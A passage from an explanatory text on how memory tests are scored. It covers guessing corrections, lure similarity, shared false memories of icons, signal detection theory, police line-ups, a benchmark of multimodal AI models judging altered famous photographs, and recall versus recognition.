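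Standing used the same correction but started from the errors. People who guess among m alternatives are wrong (m − 1)/m of the time, so multiplying the number of errors by m/(m − 1) gives the number of guesses. With two alternatives, every error implies one lucky guess, which can't be distinguished from a remembered answer.

He also ran an experiment with 2 to 32 alternatives. Four people studied sets of 100 words or 100 pictures, seeing each item for two seconds. Two days later they had to pick out old items from sequences of mostly new ones, shown one at a time. With words, the raw score fell from 84% with two alternatives to 59% with 32. The corrected scores for 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 alternatives were 69%, 75%, 57%, 73% and 58%, uneven but with no steady decline. The corrected scores for pictures stayed between 87% and 97%. The correction seems to have removed most of the effect of adding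 alternatives, but with only four people making 16 attempts each at each sequence length, the experiment could have missed a moderate trend.

Standing chose his new items at random, which makes it more likely that people without the answer would spread their guesses evenly. In many tests, people don't guess evenly. If g is the share of people without the answer who still choose correctly, then p′ = (p − g)/(1 − g). The usual formula is the special case in which g = 1/m.

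Partial knowledge makes g larger. A student who remembers only which side of the Apple logo has the bite can discard four of the eight versions and guess among the other four, so g is one in four. If this were true of every student who did not know the whole logo, the share who did know it would be (0.47 − 0.25)/0.75, or 29%. An attractive lure makes g smaller. If everyone who did not know the logo had chosen the same wrong version, g would be 0, and all 47% who chose correctly would have known it. Both cases produce the same raw score, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

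A test can let people who choose wrongly choose again. If they know nothing, their second choice should be right once in m − 1 attempts. A higher success rate suggests that they knew something about the options they had passed over. Comay (2025) used second choices to study how people decide among alternatives, with four in one experiment and 12 in another. The results suggest that people keep some, but not all, of the information about the options they did not choose. The usual correction assumes that people who answer wrongly have no such information.

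### Ten thousand pictures

In Standing's main experiment, five students looked at 10,000 photographs for five seconds each, 2,000 a day for five days. They then saw 160 pairs of one old and one new photograph, and wrote down which looked more familiar. They made 27.2 errors on average, a score of 83%. Correcting for guessing gives 66%, or about 6,600 pictures retained. Another five students who saw only 4,000 pictures scored slightly lower, at 81%, so the exact figures are uncertain with groups this small. The general result does not depend on these groups, because Standing, Conezio and Haber had already reported in *Perception and memory for pictures* that people scored over 90% after seeing 2,560 photographs.

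Standing compared ordinary pictures, such as a dog, with striking photographs, such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth. Two days after seeing 1,000 items, people retained an estimated 880 if the items were striking pictures, 770 if they were ordinary pictures and 615 if they were words.

"Retained" has a narrow meaning in these figures. The lures were random photographs from the same varied collection, so people seldom needed to remember much detail to reject them. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) point out in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* that someone who remembers seeing a wedding can reject a beach without remembering anything about that particular wedding. Standing, Conezio and Haber found that reversing the pictures in the test did not harm performance much, so the test did not require subjects to remember which way the pictures faced,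 though they may have done so.

Brady and colleagues therefore varied the lures. Fourteen adults spent five and a half hours looking at pictures of 2,500 objects, for three seconds each. They were told to remember all the details, but did not know which objects the test would include or what the lures would be. The test had 300 pairs. In 100 of them, the lure was an object of a kind they had not seen before. In another 100, it was a similar object of the same kind as the one they had seen, and in the remaining 100 it was the same object in a different state or pose.

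| Lure | Right choices | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| An object of a new kind | 92.5% | 85% |
| A similar object of the same kind | 87.6% | 75% |
| The same object in another state or pose | 87.2% | 74% |

Scores fell by only about five points with closer lures, so people had remembered far more than the general category of each object. This is the best evidence that Standing's easy test had not simply hidden a lack of detail in people's memories. It also shows that people can still choose correctly when the lures are close, if they have studied the details.

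For each pair of objects, Brady and colleagues randomly chose which one each person studied and which served as the lure. If people tended to prefer one object for its looks, the preference would help some subjects and hurt others, and would cancel out on average. Experimenters who test memory for coins or logos can't do this, because the real version is the same for everyone.

Even with such a good design, a corrected score of 75% could reflect complete memories of some objects or sketchy memories of all of them. Under the usual formula, people remember three objects in four well enough to reject the lure, and know nothing useful about the fourth. Brady and colleagues instead suppose that people remember a little detail about every object, enough to rule out three out of four similar lures. When the lure fits the remembered detail as well as the real object does, people guess, and are right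 half the time. The expected score before correction is then 75% plus 12.5%, or 87.5%, almost exactly what people achieved.

### A letter that readers can't pick out

The printed lowercase g often has two closed loops, one above the other, while the handwritten one usually has a single loop and an open tail. Wong, Wadee and colleagues (2018) call the printed form the looptail g in *The Devil's in the g-Tails* and tested how well people know its shape. Kluger (2018) reports their results in *Almost Nobody Can Write This Letter of the Alphabet Correctly*. The researchers found the looptail g in 97% of the books for adults they surveyed.

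Researchers first asked 38 adults which letters have two lowercase forms in print. Only two named g, and only one of them could draw the looptail form correctly. In the second experiment, 16 people silently read a paragraph containing 14 words with a looptail g, saying each of those words aloud. When the researchers asked them to draw the g they had just seen, half drew the open-tailed form. Only one of those who tried the looptail drew it correctly.

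In the third experiment, 25 people had to choose the correct looptail g from four versions, three of which had parts reversed. Wong told Bennett (2018, *Hopkins student finds we can’t recognize “g”s*) that she had expected everyone to succeed. Only seven did, which is 28%, or 4% after correcting for guessing. Fourteen chose a version with the whole lower half reversed.

That leaves only four people who chose the other two versions. If all 25 had guessed blindly, about half would have chosen one of those two, so most people evidently knew enough to reject both. They did not know which way the lower half faced. Among the 21 who chose either the real letter or the version with its lower half reversed, a split of 14 to 7 could easily be chance. The choices show that readers know some of the letter's shape but lack one detail, although the corrected score of 4% suggests that they know almost nothing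 about it.

The same readers recognise this letter thousands of times a day. Ordinary reading is a kind of selection test in which the lures are the other 25 letters, and readers don't need the direction of the lower half to tell g from any of them. In the second experiment, people read aloud words containing a looptail g and moments later could not draw it. Wong and colleagues suggest that people who never write a letter learn only the features that distinguish it from other letters. This explanation fits people's choices well, but the role of handwriting is less certain. In the first experiment, 22 people named a as a letter with two forms, and all 22 drew both correctly, although many people don't use the more elaborate printed a in their own handwriting either. It may just be an easier shape to remember.

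The gap between Brady and colleagues' 87% and Wong and colleagues' 28% is not due to lures alone, because the people in the picture experiment were trying to remember details, while readers have no reason to study the shape of a g. Similarly, the people in Marmie and colleagues' experiment were trying to remember the details of the dime but had had no reason to study the penny.

### Icons that people misremember in the same way

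Readers split between the real g and one reversed version, perhaps because they did not know which was right. With some familiar pictures, however, people strongly prefer a particular wrong version. Online, a false memory that many people share is called the Mandela effect, after the mistaken belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Prasad and Bainbridge (2022) studied the visual kind in *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories*.

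The researchers showed 100 adults 40 well-known logos and characters, each in three versions. One version was real, and in the other two they had added, removed, changed, moved or recoloured a feature. For example, one picture showed Mr. Monopoly as he really is, without eyewear, another showed him with a monocle, and the third showed him with glasses. People chose the version they thought was real, then rated their confidence and their familiarity with the picture.

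For seven of the 40 icons, more people chose one particular wrong version than the right one. The seven were C-3PO, Curious George, the Fruit of the Loom logo, Mr. Monopoly, Pikachu, the Volkswagen logo and Waldo. According to the University of Chicago's account of the study, the researchers had taken many of the icons from online discussions of pictures that people misremember, so seven in 40 is not an estimate of how common such errors are.

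The choice of lures also complicates the result. People who see a monocle on the screen might find it convincing without ever having remembered one. Prasad and Bainbridge addressed this in another experiment, in which 50 people drew icons from memory with no wrong versions to influence them. The same errors appeared, and according to Hackaday's *Visual Mandela Effect* (2022), they occurred in drawings from both short-term and long-term memory. The lures can't have caused the mistakes in these drawings, though some people might still find a lure convincing even if they would not have drawn the mistake themselves.

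In a further experiment, 60 people saw the real icons before the test, yet some still chose the wrong version minutes later. IFLScience's *Study finds the Mandela effect is real and incredibly difficult to explain* reports that people attributed 66.54% of their wrong choices on the misremembered icons to memory of the altered feature, compared with 44.92% on similar icons without a shared error. These are people's own explanations, which may be mistaken. But even on the comparison icons, almost half of the wrong answers did not feel like guesses, which is a problem for a correction that treats every wrong answer as a guess.

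Nobody has found a single cause for these errors. People may give Mr. Monopoly a monocle because it suits a rich man of his period. The researchers doubt that such associations explain every case. Many people remember a cornucopia, a horn full of fruit, in the Fruit of the Loom logo, but few chose the version with a plate, although fruit goes with plates much more often in daily life. This argument is not decisive, because cornucopias are common in pictures of fruit even if they are rare in daily life. Another possibility is that people have seen altered versions online. Cosmos' *Probing false memories* reports that the researchers searched the top 100 Google images for each of the seven icons and found no clear difference in what people normally see that could explain the errors.

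### The replication and the statistical mistake

Clearer Thinking's *Report #8* (2024) repeated the first experiment with 389 people. All seven icons produced the same preference for a wrong version, as did an eighth, Tom from *Tom and Jerry*.

The replicators also found a mistake in the original statistics, which they illustrate with the Apple logo. Of the first 100 people, 80 had chosen the real logo, 17 one wrong version and 3 the other. The correct test compares 80 with 17. The original analysis had apparently used a table with four entries: the 80 who chose the real logo, the 20 who did not, the 17 who chose the wrong version, and the 83 who did not. This counted each person twice, as if there were 200 people. For the seven icons, the mistake roughly doubled the test statistic. With the correct test, six of the seven preferences were still statistically reliable in the original data.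 The p-value for Waldo rose from 0.010 to 0.052, so that preference was no longer reliable, but it was reliable by the correct test in the larger sample.

Clearer Thinking also rejected the analysis meant to show that people make the same errors. Prasad and Bainbridge had split their subjects into random halves, ranked the icons by the share of correct answers in each half, and found that the two rankings correlated at 0.92. With enough people, two random halves will rank the icons similarly even if the differences between icons are tiny. Clearer Thinking simulated data in which some icons nearly always produced the same error and the others almost never did, and got a correlation of only 0.439. The number of people choosing each version is better evidence of agreement and needs no further test.

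Both studies also found that, across most of the icons, people were more often right about those they knew well and felt sure about. In both, these relationships were stronger without the misremembered icons, so unfamiliarity does not explain the errors on those icons.

Results for the Apple logo also bear on lure similarity. In the icon study, 80% chose the correct logo from three versions, or 70% after correction. Among the students who chose from eight near-copies, 47% were correct, or 39% after correction. Because the correction accounts for the number of alternatives, the remaining gap must come from the lures or from differences between the two groups of people.

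### What a score means when one lure is popular

Clearer Thinking published a test statistic for each misremembered icon, from which the number of people who made each choice can be calculated. The statistic is (a − b)²/(a + b), where a and b are the numbers who chose the right version and the favoured wrong one. For C-3PO, the statistic was 99.50 and 359 people chose one of these two versions, so 85 chose the right version and 274 the favoured wrong one. The other 30 of the 389 people chose the third version.

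| Icon | Right version | Favoured wrong version | Other wrong version | Share right | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Monopoly | 168 | 210 | 11 | 43% | 15% |
| Fruit of the Loom | 154 | 215 | 20 | 40% | 9% |
| Tom | 137 | 230 | 22 | 35% | 3% |
| Waldo | 127 | 224 | 38 | 33% | −1% |
| Volkswagen | 111 | 251 | 27 | 29% | −7% |
| Curious George | 110 | 274 | 5 | 28% | −8% |
| Pikachu | 97 | 207 | 85 | 25% | −13% |
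| C-3PO | 85 | 274 | 30 | 22% | −17% |

Blind guessing would give about 33% right, and with 389 people chance could move that by about five points either way. The score for Mr. Monopoly, 43%, is clearly above this range, yet more than half of the people chose the monocle. His corrected score of 15% has no useful meaning, because the correction assumes that people who don't know the answer choose the monocle and the glasses equally often, and 210 people chose the monocle while 11 chose the glasses. The share who knew the answer could be as high as 43%, if nobody got it right by luck, or very low, if most people only knew that he doesn't wear glasses and then chose between the other two versions.

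People chose the correct version of Waldo exactly as often as they would have by guessing. But their wrong answers split 224 to 38 between the two wrong versions, and guessing would have divided them evenly. A score at chance can therefore come from a mixture of people who know the right answer and people who share a wrong one, not only from people with no memory of the image.

For C-3PO, who has one silver leg, people scored below the 33% expected from guessing. They were therefore using some kind of information, perhaps a false memory or a feeling about what a robot like that should look like. A person who knows the answer and deliberately avoids it will also score below chance, so an investigator who suspects deliberate failure should first check whether people who answer honestly tend to choose one particular lure.

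Testing people who have never seen *Star Wars* could help separate false memory from plausibility. If people unfamiliar with C-3PO prefer the same wrong version, its appearance explains at least part of the error. Their success rate would also give a better value of g than one in three, provided that the lure attracts them as much as it attracts fans who have forgotten the leg. Experimenters without such a group can still report how many people chose each alternative. This takes one line per question and would have revealed the problem with every icon in the table.

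## Asking whether a shown item is the right one

The hit rate in an identification test means little by itself, because someone who says "yes" to everything scores 100% without remembering anything. The test therefore also needs wrong items, and the experimenter has to report the share of those that get a "yes" (the false-alarm rate).

Two groups can have the same hit rate even when one is worse at telling studied items from similar ones. In *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes*, Trelle, Henson and colleagues (2017) tested 32 adults aged 18 to 28 and 32 aged 60 to 80 on pictures of everyday objects, using lures that closely resembled the studied pictures. Both groups said "yes" to 88% of the studied pictures, but the older adults also said "yes" to 54% of the lures, compared with 39% for the younger adults.

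### Memory strength and the criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell old items from new ones and how readily they say "yes". It assumes that every item produces some strength of memory, or familiarity. Old items are stronger on average, but the two groups overlap because a new picture may resemble something else and the subject may have barely looked at a studied one. *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables* describes the usual version, in which the strengths of old and new items each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The subject sets a criterion and says "yes" to any item whose strength exceeds it.

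Suppose both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, new items have an average strength of 0, and old items have an average strength of d′. Let k be the strength at which the subject starts to say "yes", and let Φ(x) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are then

H = Φ(d′ − k) and F = Φ(−k)

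The function z reverses Φ by turning a share back into a number of standard deviations, so z(H) = d′ − k and z(F) = −k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is the subject's sensitivity. Researchers usually measure the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages, which gives

c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

At c = 0, the subject misses old items as often as they accept new ones. The value of c is positive when the subject is strict about saying "yes" and negative when they say it readily.

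The z in these formulas is easy to confuse with the standard score, which measures how far a person is from the group average. *Image memorability depends on interference in memory* (Morales-Calva, Velgekar and colleagues, 2025) describes its z as a standard score. A d′ calculated that way would depend on who else took the test, and would average zero in any group.

### A worked example

In the scene-drawing study by Bainbridge and colleagues, the average hit rate was 90.6% and the average false-alarm rate was 10.2%. The z values are 1.317 and −1.270, so d′ is about 2.59 and c is about −0.02. The group distinguished old scenes from new ones well, with almost no preference for either answer.

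If the same people became strict, with c = 1, perhaps because each false alarm cost them money, their hit rate would fall to Φ(d′/2 − c), or about 61.5%, and their false-alarm rate to about 1%. If they became equally lax, with c = −1, they would have 99% hits and 38.5% false alarms. Their memory is the same in all three cases. Subtracting false alarms from hits does not remove the effect of the criterion, because the difference is about 80 points at the neutral criterion and only 60 at the other two.

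The correction for guessing in selection tests assumes instead that people either know an item or guess. If so, people here guessed "yes" to 10.2% of the scenes they did not know, and must have known 89.5% of the old ones to reach their hit rate. A stricter person would stop guessing but still say "yes" to everything they knew, so the hit rate could not fall below 89.5%. Under signal detection theory, it could fall to 61.5%, because a strict person also rejects old scenes that are only fairly familiar.

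Experimenters can compare these predictions by changing the criterion. One way is to vary the share of old items in the test, for example 65%, 50% or 35%. People should say "yes" more readily when more of the items are old, while d′ should stay the same.

A d′ calculated from group averages is only approximate. If one person has 99% hits and 1% false alarms and another has 70% and 30%, their d′ values are 4.65 and 1.05, which average 2.85. But their average rates, 84.5% and 15.5%, give a d′ of 2.03. The people in the scene study differed a lot in their false alarms, with a standard deviation of 12.4 points around an average of 10.2%, so the average of their individual d′ values may not be 2.59. Researchers should calculate d′ for each person and then average the values.

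Another problem is that z is infinite for rates of 0% and 100%, which are common when each person sees only a few dozen items. *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting* used Hautus's correction, which adds half a "yes" to each count and one to the number of items. *Associative memory advantage in grapheme-color synesthetes* instead replaced false-alarm rates of 0 with 0.01. For someone with no false alarms on 30 new items, the choice between these two rules changes d′ by almost 0.2. Getting 28 hits out of 30 instead of 27 has a similar effect, raising d′ by 0.22.

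The lures matter as much as they do in a selection test. Morales-Calva and colleagues showed 52 young adults 160 pictures, then tested them on 80 of these, 80 unrelated new pictures, and 80 new pictures that resembled the other 80 studied ones. They scored the two kinds of new picture separately, which is sensible because a single false-alarm rate would depend on how many of each kind the experimenter included. For the similar pictures, their main score was the share of lures called new minus the share of old pictures called new. This equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it also changes with the criterion. They report that d′ for these lures gave the same findings.

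### Predicting a choice from yes/no answers

When people see an old item beside a new one and know that one of them is old, they don't need a criterion. They can simply pick the stronger. The old item's strength minus the new one's has an average of d′. If the two strengths vary independently, their variances add up to 2, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2. People choose correctly whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

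Φ(d′/√2)

A d′ of 2.59 gives about 97% correct when the person chooses between one old item and one new item. In a yes/no test with equal numbers of old and new items, the same d′ gives at most Φ(d′/2), or 90% correct. A person who scores 90% on the yes/no test and 97% on the two-item choice may therefore have used the same information in both.

The prediction should hold when the lures in both tests are equally similar to the old items, the strengths of old and new items vary by the same amount, the criterion stays constant, and the two items in a pair have unrelated strengths. Real tests often violate at least one of these conditions.

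People's criteria probably drift during a test. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* repeats Wickelgren and Norman's warning that a d′ calculated from hits and false alarms mixes variation in memory with variation in the criterion. A drifting criterion makes the yes/no d′ underestimate a person's memory, so they will do better on a choice test than that d′ predicts.

Close lures also violate the assumption that the strengths of the two items are unrelated. Two similar umbrellas may both seem familiar because the subject owns one like them. That shared familiarity can cause a false alarm when the wrong umbrella appears alone, but it cancels out when the subject compares the two. If the strengths within pairs have a positive correlation r, the standard deviation of their difference is √(2(1 − r)) instead of √2, so people choose correctly more often.

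### The same people in both formats

Trelle and colleagues gave everyone both kinds of test. In their first experiment, people studied 200 pictures for three seconds each, judging how pleasant each object looked, and then counted backwards for a minute. In half the test, they saw a studied picture beside its near-copy and chose one. In the other half, they saw either a studied picture or the near-copy of one, and said whether it was old. They then repeated the whole procedure with new pictures. A second experiment, with 34 younger and 45 older adults, varied the number of pictures in the list.

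The table applies the formula to their published averages, so the values of d′ and the predictions are approximate.

| Group and pictures studied | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Predicted choice score | Actual choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, 200 | 88% | 39% | 1.45 | 85% | 88% |
| Older, 200 | 88% | 54% | 1.07 | 78% | 85% |
| Younger, 180 | 86% | 33% | 1.52 | 86% | 90% |
| Older, 180 | 87% | 45% | 1.25 | 81% | 84% |
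| Younger, 300 | 84% | 33% | 1.43 | 84% | 87% |
| Older, 60 | 87% | 42% | 1.33 | 83% | 88% |

People did better on the choice test than predicted every time, by about three to seven points. Averaging across people is unlikely to explain this, because Trelle and colleagues calculated d′ for each person and also found higher sensitivity in the choice test.

Unequal variation could explain some of the gap between predicted and actual scores. If memory strength varies 25% more for studied pictures than for lures, the predictions for the first experiment rise from 85% to 86% for the younger adults and from 78% to 80% for the older ones. A drifting criterion or shared familiarity within pairs could account for the rest. All of these explanations assume that people use the same memory in both formats.

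### Does choosing depend less on recollection?

Trelle and colleagues prefer another explanation, which distinguishes recollection, which brings back specific details, from a general feeling of familiarity. A near-copy of a studied umbrella feels familiar, so a person who sees it alone has to recall the original and notice a difference before they can reject it. A person who sees both umbrellas can pick the one that feels more familiar. On this view, a yes/no test with close lures depends heavily on recollection and a choice test depends on it less.

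People's own reports fit this view only weakly. In the first experiment, people marked each answer as based on remembered details or on familiarity. The younger adults answered correctly from familiarity on 20% of the choice trials and for 15% of the old pictures in the yes/no test. But they still reported remembered details for 68% of the choices and 73% of the old pictures. These reports are also an imperfect guide to what people retrieved, since the older adults wrongly accepted a third of the lures while claiming to remember specific details.

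If older people mainly have trouble with recollection, choosing should help them more than it helps younger people. It did not in the first experiment, where the age gap in d′ was about the same in both formats, or in the second when both groups had studied 180 pictures. The age gap differed between formats only when Trelle and colleagues combined the results from both list lengths, 60 and 180 pictures for the older adults and 180 and 300 for the younger. The older adults then chose about as well as the younger ones but did worse in the yes/no test. Trelle and colleagues conclude that age reduces both the detail in people's memories and their ability to retrieve it.

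This comparison gave the older adults much shorter lists, and so a shorter session and less to keep in mind. Trelle and colleagues reply that an easier session should have helped in both formats, whereas the shorter lists reliably improved only the choice scores. This is reasonable, but a drifting criterion for saying "yes" could also have hidden an improvement in the yes/no test.

Forty-two of the older adults came back for other tests. In one, they judged whether two complicated objects on the screen matched, which needs careful perception but no memory. People who did well at this had a higher d′ in the choice test than those who did badly (1.67 against 1.37), but nearly the same d′ in the yes/no test (1.28 against 1.20). This supports the idea that a choice test is a more direct measure of the detail in memory. But people who were good at recalling stories, word pairs and figures did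 better in both formats, with a d′ of 1.85 against 1.19 for choosing and 1.53 against 0.94 for yes/no. Trelle and colleagues had not expected the link with choosing. It was no weaker than the link with yes/no answers, although it should have been if people can choose without much recollection.

Results from patients with memory disorders are also hard to interpret. In *Measuring forgetting*, Elliott, Isaac and Muhlert (2014) discuss a comparison of several recognition tests in H.M., a patient with severe amnesia. His results differed between forced choice, yes/no, and a version in which he judged whether each picture was new, and varied least in forced choice. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the tests may just have differed in difficulty, and advise researchers to try out their materials first. A difference between formats is evidence of different kinds of memory only if it is larger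 than the difference the formats would produce when testing the same memory.

### Police line-ups and show-ups

In a police line-up, the witness sees one suspect among several fillers, people the police know to be innocent, and may pick someone or reject them all. This combines selection and identification, because the witness has to compare the faces and decide whether the best match is good enough. In a show-up, the witness sees only the suspect and says "yes" or "no", which is why *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* compares it to an old/new recognition test.

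Line-up experiments have to include some line-ups without the culprit. If the culprit is always there, a witness who picks someone every time can look more reliable than a cautious one, just as a person who always says "yes" gets a perfect hit rate. Line-ups without the culprit show how often witnesses pick an innocent person, which matters because the police may have arrested the wrong suspect.

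The theory can show what fillers do. Suppose that a witness has a d′ of 1.5 for telling the culprit from a stranger, that the fillers and an innocent suspect look equally like the culprit, and that all the faces vary independently. The witness picks the most familiar face if it passes a criterion halfway between the two averages, and uses the same criterion for a show-up. The expected results are:

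| | Show-up | Line-up of six |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: picks the culprit | 77% | 59% |
| Culprit present: picks a filler | – | 35% |
| Culprit present: picks nobody | 23% | 6% |
| Culprit absent: picks the innocent suspect | 23% | 13% |
| Culprit absent: picks a filler | – | 66% |
| Culprit absent: picks nobody | 77% | 21% |

A line-up protects an innocent suspect because most witnesses who choose wrongly pick a filler, whom nobody will prosecute, whereas every mistaken "yes" at a show-up identifies the suspect. The police also learn that a witness who picks a filler is unreliable.

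But the line-up in this example does not make the witness better at telling guilty from innocent. A stricter witness at a show-up could match the line-up's 13% rate of false identifications and still identify the culprit 65% of the time, compared with 59% at the line-up. If real line-ups do better than show-ups at the same rate of false identifications, the reason must be something this simple model leaves out. For example, witnesses may benefit from seeing the faces together, as people did with the near-copies of objects. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* makes the related point that the measured accuracy of a procedure depends on more than how well memory separates targets from fillers.

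The protection also depends on the fillers. If the witness described a man with a beard and only the suspect has one, five clean-shaven fillers protect him very little. As with other selection tests, experimenters can check for this with people who never saw the crime. If a line-up of six is fair, about one in six of these people should pick the suspect when given only the description.

### Famous photographs with one fact changed

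Experimenters can give AI models an identification test by showing them a famous image and asking whether it is real. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mandela-Bench* with 36 multimodal models, which take both images and text. They used an image editor to alter well-known photographs, paintings, film stills and memes, making 1,359 versions that each contradict one recorded fact. In one, George Orwell, who died in 1950, stands among the photographers at the 1986 World Cup final. The test also had 474 untouched originals and 148 images with a harmless edit, such as a bystander's face replaced with an unknown person's.

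Bao and colleagues first asked the models whether each image was real or fake, and why. In a second version, they told the models to check the people, the event and the period against known historical facts. If "fake" counts as "yes", their results give an approximate d′ and c for each model. The calculation counts every original that a model did not call real as a false alarm, even if the model's answer was unclear.

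| Model and question | Altered images called fake | Originals not accepted as real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, simple | 66.3% | 5.3% | 2.04 | 0.60 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, told to check | 80.5% | 11.8% | 2.04 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6, simple | 40.9% | 4.2% | 1.50 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.6, told to check | 61.0% | 8.4% | 1.66 | 0.55 |
| Kimi-K3, simple | 45.5% | 4.4% | 1.59 | 0.91 |
| Kimi-K3, told to check | 61.7% | 7.8% | 1.72 | 0.56 |
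| Gemma-4-31B, simple | 67.0% | 55.7% | 0.30 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-4-31B, told to check | 83.9% | 66.0% | 0.58 | −0.70 |

With the simple question, Gemma-4-31B caught slightly more of the altered images than Gemini-3.8-Flash. But it also rejected more than half of the originals, so its answers gave very little information about which images were altered. The instruction to check the facts raised Gemini's detection rate by 14 points without changing its sensitivity (d′), so the increase came from a lower criterion, meaning a greater readiness to call any image altered. The instruction raised sensitivity a little for GPT-5.6 and Kimi-K3, but most of their extra detections also came from a lower criterion.

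A model can correctly call an image fake for a bad reason, such as an imaginary problem with the lighting. Bao and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model both called the image fake and correctly identified what someone had inserted, removed or replaced. When told to check, Gemini-3.8-Flash did both for 55.1% of the edited images and GPT-5.6, the next best, for 36.0%. Another AI model graded the explanations. In a sample of 206 answers, it agreed with human graders 95.2% of the time on whether the explanation was good enough to count.

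The models did much better with objects than with people. With the simple question, Gemini correctly identified 79.2% of the objects that didn't belong but only 27.5% of the changes involving people. Every other model scored below 10% on the changes involving people.

### Memory, knowledge or poor eyesight

A model could fail because it hasn't learned the relevant fact, can't detect the change, or relies on its memory of the original image. Bao and colleagues used several controls to tell these causes apart.

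The harmless edits show that the models were not just detecting traces of the editing software, because each model called these images fake at most seven percentage points more often than it did the originals. This also means that the models rarely detect a change that doesn't contradict something they have learned.

To test knowledge of the facts, Bao and colleagues asked the models, using text alone, whether the inserted person could have been at the event. Gemini, GPT-5.6 and Kimi-K3 answered "no" 80% to 84% of the time. But "no" was the right answer to every question in this score, so a model that always answered "no" would get 100%. Two of the smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, scored 99.1% and 100%, although neither could explain a single altered image. To measure a model's knowledge, the test would also need a matching set of questions about people who really were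 there.

The test of perception is better. Bao and colleagues replaced the famous person's face with an artificial one in 132 images. When asked who was in the picture, Kimi-K3 still named the original person 62.1% of the time. The researchers then showed it the original and replacement faces from 119 pairs, one face at a time, and asked whether each was the named person. Kimi-K3 answered correctly for both faces in 55 pairs, yet it called 63.6% of the full altered photographs from those pairs real. Gemini answered correctly for both faces in 81 pairs and called 29.6% of the full altered photographs from those pairs real.

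This time the researchers checked whether the models were just agreeing with the name in the question. With 40 real faces, Kimi-K3 answered "yes" to the right name 87.5% of the time and to a wrong one 10%. GPT-5.6 answered "no" for 112 of the 119 original faces, but only because it declines to identify real people from their faces, so its results don't measure what it can see.

A model that can judge a face alone may still fail to look at it closely in a full photograph. In other cases it notices the new face but finds a reason to think the photograph is real. Kimi-K3 saw an altered version of the 1948 photograph of Harry Truman holding a newspaper that wrongly announced his defeat. It said the man was not Truman but probably a broadcaster posing with the paper, and called the photograph real. When asked separately who was in the picture, it named Truman.

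Bao and colleagues also tested whether recognising the scene makes edits harder to spot. They took 145 images edited to include an extra person away from the main figures, and cropped them to keep the edited area but remove the familiar composition. In some versions, they added a caption with the true event and date. When told to check the facts, Kimi-K3 caught 35.9% of the changes in the full images and 82.8% in the crops. But its false alarms on originals rose from about 7% to 43% and its d′ stayed at 1.1, so cropping mostly made it more likely to report a change whether or not there was one. With both the crop and the caption, it caught 62.8% with about 14% false alarms, for a d′ of 1.4.

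That increase is small for one model. But all 21 models that recognised at least half of the full images and caught at least a tenth of the changes had better balanced accuracy (the average of their scores on altered and original images) with the captioned crop. The same caption on the full image did not help them identify the inserted people. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that recognising a famous scene makes models judge the picture they remember instead of the one they are shown.

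Cropping also makes the inserted person more prominent and leaves less of the image to search, which could help even without interference from memory. Bao and colleagues counter that models that recognised few of the scenes gained almost nothing from the same crops. But those models could hardly identify any of the inserted people in either version, so they may have been too weak to benefit. A better comparison would be to show the stronger models pictures of obscure events, cropped in the same way.

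## Whether the formats measure the same memory

People usually score higher when they recognise things than when they reproduce them, but that alone does not show that the two kinds of test measure different memories. An easy exam also gives higher marks than a hard one, and both may rank the students in the same order. A change of format can raise or lower everyone's score, or change which people or items score highest.

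The invented scores below keep these effects apart. Two people study common and rare words and take both kinds of test.

| | Common words recalled | Rare words recalled | Common words recognised | Rare words recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the better memory | 60% | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Person with the worse memory | 40% | 20% | 65% | 75% |

Recognition gives higher scores throughout, but the same person comes first in both formats, so either test can be used to rank the two people. However, both people recall more of the common words and recognise more of the rare ones. A researcher studying which kind of word people remember better would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

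### Four accounts of recall and recognition

The simplest account is that each item has a single strength in memory, and recall requires more strength than recognition. Tulving describes two reasons psychologists gave for this in the 1960s: a person recalling a word has to find it among far more alternatives than a recognition test offers, and needs more information to reproduce a word than to identify it. If this account is right, anyone who can recall a word can also recognise it. Whatever strengthens a memory should improve both scores. Apart from chance differences, people should rank in the same order on both tests, and so should items.

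Another account holds that people recall words by thinking of candidates, then checking whether each one was on the list. A recognition test supplies the candidate, so people only have to check it. If g is the probability of thinking of the right word and r the probability of recognising it, the probability of recall is g × r. Something that makes a word easier to think of but harder to recognise can therefore improve recall and harm recognition. Recall still can't be higher than recognition, because every recalled word has passed the same check.

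On a third account, retrieval depends on how well the cue matches the original context. Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, call this the encoding specificity hypothesis. In their experiments, people studied words beside weak associates, and later recalled many more of the words when shown those associates than when given no cue. If the hypothesis is right, a word printed on a recognition test is also a cue, and it may work less well than the cue in a recall test, so either format can give the higher score.

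The last account is based on the distinction between recollection and familiarity that Trelle and colleagues used. People can recognise an item through either, but need recollection to reproduce it. They should therefore recognise many things that they can't reproduce, and the items that feel most familiar may not be the ones that people reproduce most often. *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (2007) supports the distinction by arguing that an artificial neural network needs to store only one bit per pattern, old or new, to judge familiarity, but must store the pattern's content to recall it. The number of patterns that such a network can recall grows with the square root of its number of connections, so a network with 100 times as many connections can recall only ten times as many patterns. This fits people's ability to recognise thousands of pictures, but the result is about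 simplified networks and doesn't establish that the brain stores the two kinds of information separately.

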